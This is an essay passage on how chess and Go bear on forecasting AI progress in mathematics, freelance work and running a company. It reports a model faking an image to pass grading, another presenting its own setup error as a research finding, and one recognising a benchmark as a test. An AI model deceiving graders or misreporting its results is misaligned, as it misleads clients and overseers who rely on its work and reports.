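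So a person could still improve on an engine's play eight years after Deep Blue's victory, even without being a strong player. In his 2013 book *Average Is Over*, the economist Tyler Cowen still thought the best teams of people and engines were stronger than engines alone. The date when this stopped being true is uncertain, because tournaments in which such teams played unaided engines became rare. Correspondence chess, which allows engines, gives only indirect evidence. Nearly all games between its top players now end in draws, which leaves little room for a person to improve on the engine's moves. The teams' advantage probably lasted at least fifteen years after 1997 and then almost disappeared.

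A more recent example from Go concerns the analysis of only one position. Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Japanese collection from the early 1700s, is a whole-board fight in which more than a dozen stones can be captured at once, but capturing them too early loses. Wu told Go Magic that the ordinary KataGo was "basically hopeless" at it because such positions almost never occur in normal games. He trained a special version that played only from this position, and within a week it found moves he had not seen in earlier analyses. Enthusiasts then trained it for months and checked its ideas by hand. Wu thinks that for a time, people and KataGo together did slightly better than either could alone.

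### How many games it takes to learn

Human beginners, like networks, have trouble with groups that form rings. Under a common rule, an eye is false, and won't keep a group alive, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule can fail when the group forms a ring, because the stones around the eye are also connected the long way around. According to Wu, most people understand this after a few examples, while a network needs a great many and still makes mistakes in unusual cases.

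People also need far fewer games than programs to become strong. In 2016, for their survey *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when a program would beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played. They put Lee Sedol's lifetime total at about 50,000. The median answer was 17.6 years, or about 2034, although AlphaGo had already beaten Lee. Later rounds of the survey kept the question.

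AlphaGo Zero needed roughly 2.5 million games, 50 times Lee's total, to overtake the version of AlphaGo that beat him. Training on human games did not make programs learn as efficiently as Lee either. At 150 moves a game, his 50,000 games contain 7.5 million positions. Clark and Storkey's network learned from twice as many positions, all from strong players' games, and reached only about 4 or 5 kyu without search.

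Counting only the games they have played makes people look like somewhat more efficient learners than they are, because professionals also have teachers, solve thousands of problems and study other people's games. Since 2017, they have also learned from programs. Shin told Seoul Shinmun that the top players have memorized most of the moves that programs recommend, and he won the second game with the help of a sequence he had studied with programs. His play therefore now draws indirectly on the millions of games that programs have played against themselves.

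## What two board games can say about timing in other fields

Machines took decades to get from a beginner's level to the top at both chess and Go. These two cases, along with a few other games with known dates, offer a little evidence about how long machines might take in other work, such as proving theorems or running a company. But how long a game took probably matters less than whether the other field also lets a machine make up for its weak skills with its strong ones.

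### How long machines took to cross the human range

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has estimated how long programs took to get from one level of human skill to another in several tasks.

| Task | Starting level | Final level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner (1957) | Above the highest human rating (2006) | About 49 |
| Go | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 30 |
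| Draughts (checkers) | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 30 |
| StarCraft, a video game | Beginner (1998) | Strong professional (2018) | About 21 |
| Classifying photographs | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 |

The dates are less certain than they look. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) starts counting in 1957 because a diagram by Moravec puts a program from that year at about 800, although AI Impacts could not find where he got the number. It stops counting in 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2,902 on a Swedish list and Kasparov, the top-rated human, was rated 2,851. Stopping at Deep Blue's win would give 40 years instead of 49.

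For StarCraft, Korzekwa (2020) dated the start of the period from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The period ends with DeepMind's AlphaStar beating MaNa, a professional who seems to have placed 13th in that year's championship series. Korzekwa takes this win to show that AlphaStar played at a broadly high professional level, which falls short of beating the best human. He adds that AlphaStar compares less well with people if it can't give commands faster than they can. Its speed may therefore have made up for weaker strategy, much as calculation did for Deep Blue.

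Four games leave a very wide range for the next task. Suppose a forecaster treats them as random draws from a larger set of tasks, counts "over 30" as 30, and assumes that durations are lognormal, meaning they vary by ratios. The middle estimate is then 31 years, and the 95% range for a fifth task is 9 to 107 years. Adding the three years for classifying photographs widens that range, which then starts below one year and ends above 500. A forecaster could reasonably leave that case out because it covers only part of the human range, but the forecast shouldn't depend so much on one such decision.

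The games are not a random sample of tasks either. Researchers can measure how long machines took to master a task only after they have done so, so the slowest tasks are missing. Tasks that machines mastered quickly may be missing too, because nobody had time to keep records. The cases also overlap, since programmers used much the same search methods in chess and checkers, and DeepMind built both AlphaGo and AlphaStar. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* lists only one further study, on diagnosing an eye disease.

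I would be wrong to leave the calendar out of it, though.

A year of work brought a very different amount of progress in 1957 than it does in 2026, because hardware, budgets and methods have changed. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best AI models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs. Those runs were at the base difficulty, so the result doesn't show that the models beat the best players. But a model that has already learned relevant skills elsewhere starts partway through the range of skill, whereas the first chess programs started from nothing.

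The two games are therefore a poor reference class for estimating how many years something will take. The argument for using them anyway is that few other fields have both a known date when machines overtook the best humans and a long record of forecasts to compare with it. The main objection is that programmers chose games partly because games suit computers, and the features that make games suitable also let a strong skill outweigh a weak one.

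### What let one skill make up for another

The rules of chess and Go are fixed and complete. A program that looks twelve plies ahead knows exactly which positions can arise, so calculating better than its opponent helps at every move. In a negotiation, the other side can do things nobody listed in advance, so looking ahead is only as good as the guess about what those things are.

A game also ends in one result that everyone accepts. Deep Blue's wins counted in full even though its judgement was poor. Where a client, an editor or a court assesses each part of the work separately, strength in one part may not make up for a fault in another.

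Go programs can also practice quickly. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, and a lost game wasted only electricity. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman point out in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that a game has few legal moves and that a program can return to an earlier position and try another move. Outside games, they argue, learning from a final result gets exponentially harder as the work gets longer. If each step has a chance *q* of leading to a dead end, a learner that acts at random gets through *H* steps with probability (1 − *q*)^*H*. With *q* at 5%, that is 36% for 20 steps and 0.6% for 100, so almost every attempt at the longer task ends without a useful signal.

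Finally, many jobs have a stage that requires the worker's weakest skill, whereas a game requires it only if the opponent can force its use, as the ring attack on KataGo did. Suppose a project has ten steps and fails if any step fails. A machine that succeeds 99% of the time at each of nine steps and 40% of the time at the tenth completes 37% of projects. Making it perfect at the nine steps raises the completion rate only to 40%, while doubling its success rate at the tenth instead raises it to 73%.

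A machine can get around this if it can detect when the weak step has failed and try again. Three independent tries at 40% give a 78% chance that at least one works, which is nearly as good as doubling the success rate of a single try. Extra attempts can therefore replace skill when checking is reliable and takes little effort. Mathematics allows better checking than almost any other field.

### Mathematics

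On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the company tried the model on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of results. The results cover 90 of the 500 top open problems on one list. The month before, the same model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours, according to *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

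The solved problems range from algebra and geometry to probability and logic, and Hindustan Times reports that many had stumped experts for decades. The model solved them in weeks. OpenAI has not released data on which of the 4,000 problems the model could not solve, so outsiders cannot check whether its failures come from the same missing skill.

Very little in the record up to January suggested that AI would improve at mathematics this quickly. *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) describes AI at the end of 2025 as better at mathematics than students but worse than professors. In a January interview, published by Epoch AI as *Daniel Litt AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt put the models at about the level of a contest problem. By May a model had disproved a conjecture that had stood since 1946. AlphaGo took nineteen months to go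 from beating its first professional to beating the top-ranked player, and AI seems to have made comparable progress in mathematics in less than a year.

Some forecasts about AI in mathematics did well. In December 2025 the Fields medalist Terence Tao predicted in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that within the next few years AI would work through the literature and solve thousands of conjectures, a few of them high-profile. This largely happened within a year. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medalist, wrote in 2000 that computers would transform pure mathematics over the next century, after a short "golden age" in which they did the duller work for people. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* quotes a Carnegie Mellon University team who thought in April 2026 that the golden age was just beginning. Six months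 later a model was solving open problems from one prompt. In chess, by contrast, people could improve on an engine's play for at least fifteen years after 1997.

Judging by OpenAI's figures, strong skills seem to have made up for weak ones here to some extent. A mathematician can work seriously on only a few hard problems in a career, so choosing tractable ones is a large part of the skill. The model didn't need to choose, because it could fail at nine problems in ten and still produce hundreds of results, with an average of about three hours of computing per solution. Deep Blue similarly examined millions of poor moves because it could not tell in advance which ones were worth examining.

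But a large number of attempts does not explain everything the model achieved. A lucky find can settle a question by counterexample, but a general proof has to cover every case. The release included a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. As thezvi reports, it shows that a certain function has no zeros in an entire strip, whereas the best earlier result covered a region that kept getting thinner. This was one of the few results that took more than one prompt. So the model had probably also become good at constructing arguments, and mathematics is a less pure case of compensation than chess was.

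A proof can also pass checking without answering the question people meant to ask. Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every line of a proof, confirms only that the proof establishes the statement as someone wrote it down. If that statement mistranslates the question, better proving won't fix it. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes Left to Solve, a website where volunteers' AI agents submit Lean proofs. Some agents have correctly proved a badly translated question, and the site has a separate category for these cases.

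A further objection is that solving problems is only part of mathematics. After the Navier–Stokes result, 28 Fields medalists signed an open letter, since joined by more than 8,000 colleagues, warning that using open problems to test models could close off lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding. This complicates forecasting because understanding can't be checked the way a proof can. 2026 is a fair date for when machines overtook people at settling well-stated open problems, but no similar event would mark the year when a machine became the better mathematician.

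### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects, such as drawing a floor plan from site photographs or animating an advertisement. The score is the share of projects on which human judges rate the AI's work at least as good as what a paid professional delivered for the same brief. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* with 240 projects, and the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5.2* that the model scored 41.3%.

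A share can't exceed 100%, so extending a straight line soon gives nonsense. The usual alternative is a logistic curve, an S shape on which the odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, grow by the same factor every month:

score after *t* months = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* + *bt*)))

The two scores give *a* = −3.66 and *b* = 0.255. The odds rose from 0.026 to 0.70, a factor of 27, so they doubled about every 2.7 months. At that pace, the score reaches 50% six weeks after the second score, around the turn of 2027, and 90% ten months after it, in September 2027.

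Two points always fit such a curve perfectly, so the scores in between are a better test of it.

| Date | Best model | Score | Score on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 20% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 35% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 41.3% |

Progress was slower than the curve for a year and then jumped. A forecaster who fitted the same kind of curve to the first and third rows would have expected 50% in May 2027 and 90% in April 2028. One new model brought the 90% date forward by seven months. In thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the gain on this index stands out from a list of benchmarks on which Fable 5.2 was often barely better than Opus 5.5, and sometimes worse.

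Better models account for only part of the rise. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which reported the July result, describes a much stronger set-up than before. Each agent had up to 24 hours per project and over thirty professional programs. A second agent criticized the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. These are real gains in what AI can do for a client, but they are partly one-off, like AlphaGo's move from one graphics processor to eight.

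The larger risk to the forecast is a skill that doesn't improve. The Center for AI Safety found that models finished some work in minutes that would take a person hours, but still couldn't do other work that takes a professional little time, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game. Suppose 30% of the projects need such a skill and the models never acquire it. A logistic curve that levels off at 70% also passes through both scores, and it reaches 50% in early January 2027, less than three weeks after the other curve. By May it would be at 62% and the other curve at 76%. Until then, a forecaster could hardly tell from the scores which curve the models were following. There was also no warning in Zen's rank before it stopped rising in 2012.

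New models can also end a plateau abruptly. According to Mynavi News' *「Claude Fable 5.2」「Mythos 5.2」発表 性能と速度を向上、API料金は20％引き下げ* (2026), Anthropic had teams of about 1,000 agents rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The team running on Opus 5.5 finished 26% of it in 18 hours, then made almost no progress in the next 12. A team set up the same way with Fable 5.2 finished the whole proof in 30 hours. Extra time did little for the older model, much as extra simulations had not helped Go programs with their worst positions.

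Practice that takes little human effort is harder to arrange for these projects than in mathematics. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace the human ones and tuned it on earlier models. When it graded two newer models, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for the human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture that was supposed to show its 3D model of a bathroom, and a judge would have to open the 3D file to catch this. A model trained against such a judge could learn to produce convincing fakes.

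### Why 50% would not be a crossing

A score of 50% against the world chess champion means equality with the best human, but 50% on the Remote Labor Index would mean much less. The Index compares the AI with whichever professional did the job, who may not be among the best. Ties also count as wins for the AI. If judges called 30% of comparisons between equally good workers a tie, each worker would score 65% against the other under this rule, so a machine that scored 50% would still be weaker than the professional.

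The average also covers very different kinds of work. A model could reach 50% by matching professionals half the time in every field, or by always matching them in half the fields and never in the rest. In the second case, it would already have caught up with ordinary professionals, though not necessarily top ones, in half the fields, but the average would be almost no help in predicting when it would catch up in the others.

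Forecasters can also reach very different conclusions about how close machines are to matching professionals depending on which test they use. In autumn 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, in which experts compared AI and human work on tasks from 44 occupations without knowing which was which. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to matching the professionals in nearly all sectors. At about the same time, the best score on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance projects, was 2.5%. GDPval's tasks gave the model all the necessary context, while the freelance projects required it to manage many files and programs over a longer job.

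In *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, says that people working with AI will at first do better than either alone, but that "as with chess it will eventually be more efficient to use AIs alone". If AI stayed weak at one skill, that first stage would last longer, because a person could supply the skill the machine lacked.

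### Part marks and whole tasks

Staff at the research group Epoch AI tested models on their own work, such as designing graphics and planning experiments. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, yet a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one case, a mistake of judgement spoiled an otherwise competent pilot experiment. GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of its runs returned no answer, and it then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing.

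A model can score 65% and still rarely produce acceptable work. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently 65% of the time, it meets all ten about 1% of the time. To have an even chance of meeting all ten, it must meet each one about 93% of the time. So a score that gives partial credit can rise steadily for years while the share of acceptable work stays near zero, and then that share can rise very fast. Epoch had already dropped one simple chart-making task from the test because a model now usually gets it right the first time, and staff now give it part of that work. A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for employees.

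Other tests show the same gap. On OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, thezvi lists 89% for Fable 5.2 with partial credit and 55% without. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a legal benchmark whose main measure gives zero for a single material error, such as an invented citation. This is close to a pure weakest-link rule, since good legal reasoning can't make up for the error.

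*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to score general ability that shows how uneven it is. The paper defines artificial general intelligence as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It adapts human psychological tests to measure ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, knowledge and visual processing. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% overall and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, but both scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

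With these figures, the forecast depends heavily on whether we extend the average score or the lowest one. The average rose 30 points in two years, and at that pace it would reach 100% in about 2028. The lowest score didn't rise, so extending it gives no date. Hendrycks and colleagues do not offer the total as a forecast of automation, and they designed the tests to stop a model from using one ability in place of another. In real work, a model would be free to do so. One that can't store memories may get by with written notes, as a person with a poor memory does.

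Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a high score in one ability can hide the complete absence of another in a simple average. He recalculates the scores with the same family of formulas, which ranges from the additive rule to the weakest-link rule.

| Type of average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (additive) | 27% | 58% |
| Exponent of 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
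| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's combined score | 7% | 24% |

The combined score averages over all exponents from 1 to −1. Fourati notes that GPT-5's results on a hard reasoning test are closer to 24% than to 58%, but one match is weak support for a formula.

The stricter averages also depend on an arbitrary choice. A score of zero on any ability would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced it with one millionth. Using one hundredth instead would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 16% to about 39%, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. Raising only the memory score from 0 to 30% would lift the ordinary average by three points and the geometric mean to about 55%. A forecaster who believes in bottlenecks should therefore look almost entirely at the worst ability.

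Definitions of general intelligence differ in the same way. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the test by Hendrycks and colleagues requires parity in every ability, so great strength in some abilities can't make up for falling short in others. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, requires only that an AI be as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and he calls Fable 5.2 "almost" there. Two forecasters using these different definitions could agree on what every future model will be able to do and still give dates many years apart.

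### Running a company

Barak and Edelman doubt that extra calculation would help much in work with distant goals. They compare it to weather forecasting. A sophisticated model is much more accurate than a simple rule a few days ahead, but the gap shrinks as the forecast reaches further ahead, and eventually neither does better than the seasonal average. They expect the same in business and politics, where many unpredictable people interact over years. An AI engineer would therefore be worth far more than an AI chief executive, and a company run by a person with AI engineers and advisers would be at little disadvantage against one run entirely by AI.

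Barak and Edelman take their evidence about people from Swedish army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average man, compared with 1.2 for doctors and 1 for economists. They argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, companies would choose leaders from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

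The test scores support a weaker conclusion than that. If a job depends equally on twelve unrelated traits, someone three standard deviations above average overall will typically be only about 0.87 above average on each. So the Swedish figures fit a job in which calculation is one of many traits that matter. Under an additive rule, a machine with a large enough lead in calculation could still outperform people in such a job. That lead would not be enough if, as Barak and Edelman also argue, more calculation adds nothing beyond some point.

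Chess and Go also had diminishing returns, but programs still passed the champions. An extra ply of search was worth less at greater depths, and KataGo may now be within a stone of perfect play. Diminishing returns keep a machine from overtaking people only if they set in before it has made up for its deficits. Barak and Edelman think that in long-range strategy they set in at roughly the level people have already reached, but nobody has measured this.

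Readers of their essay raised two other objections. The first was that an AI needs only one long-term strategy that works, so showing that most would fail is not enough. The second questioned the division between kinds of work. Scientists can follow a plan for decades, as Richard Hamilton's program for the Poincaré conjecture did before it led to Grigori Perelman's proof, while many executives think mainly about the next quarter. If so, success in mathematics may be stronger evidence about long-range planning than Barak and Edelman allow. But mathematicians can check a finished proof however it was reached, and there is no equivalent check for a company's strategy.

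The limited evidence from 2026 is mixed. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year. It screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sales staff about planned park and water projects. For the first issue, it read public agendas from 201 local governments. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had given him the plan. But he stopped before the business opened, and doubted that the model could yet run a business consistently by itself.

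Fable 5.2 also did poorly on Vending-Bench, a simulated business. According to the company that runs the test, as thezvi reports, the model paid 40% more for its stock, avoided financial risk and had trouble with its memory. It also recognized the test and suspected that suppliers' failures were traps, so its caution may not carry over to a real shop. A real shop would be a better test, but each result would take a year and depend heavily on luck.
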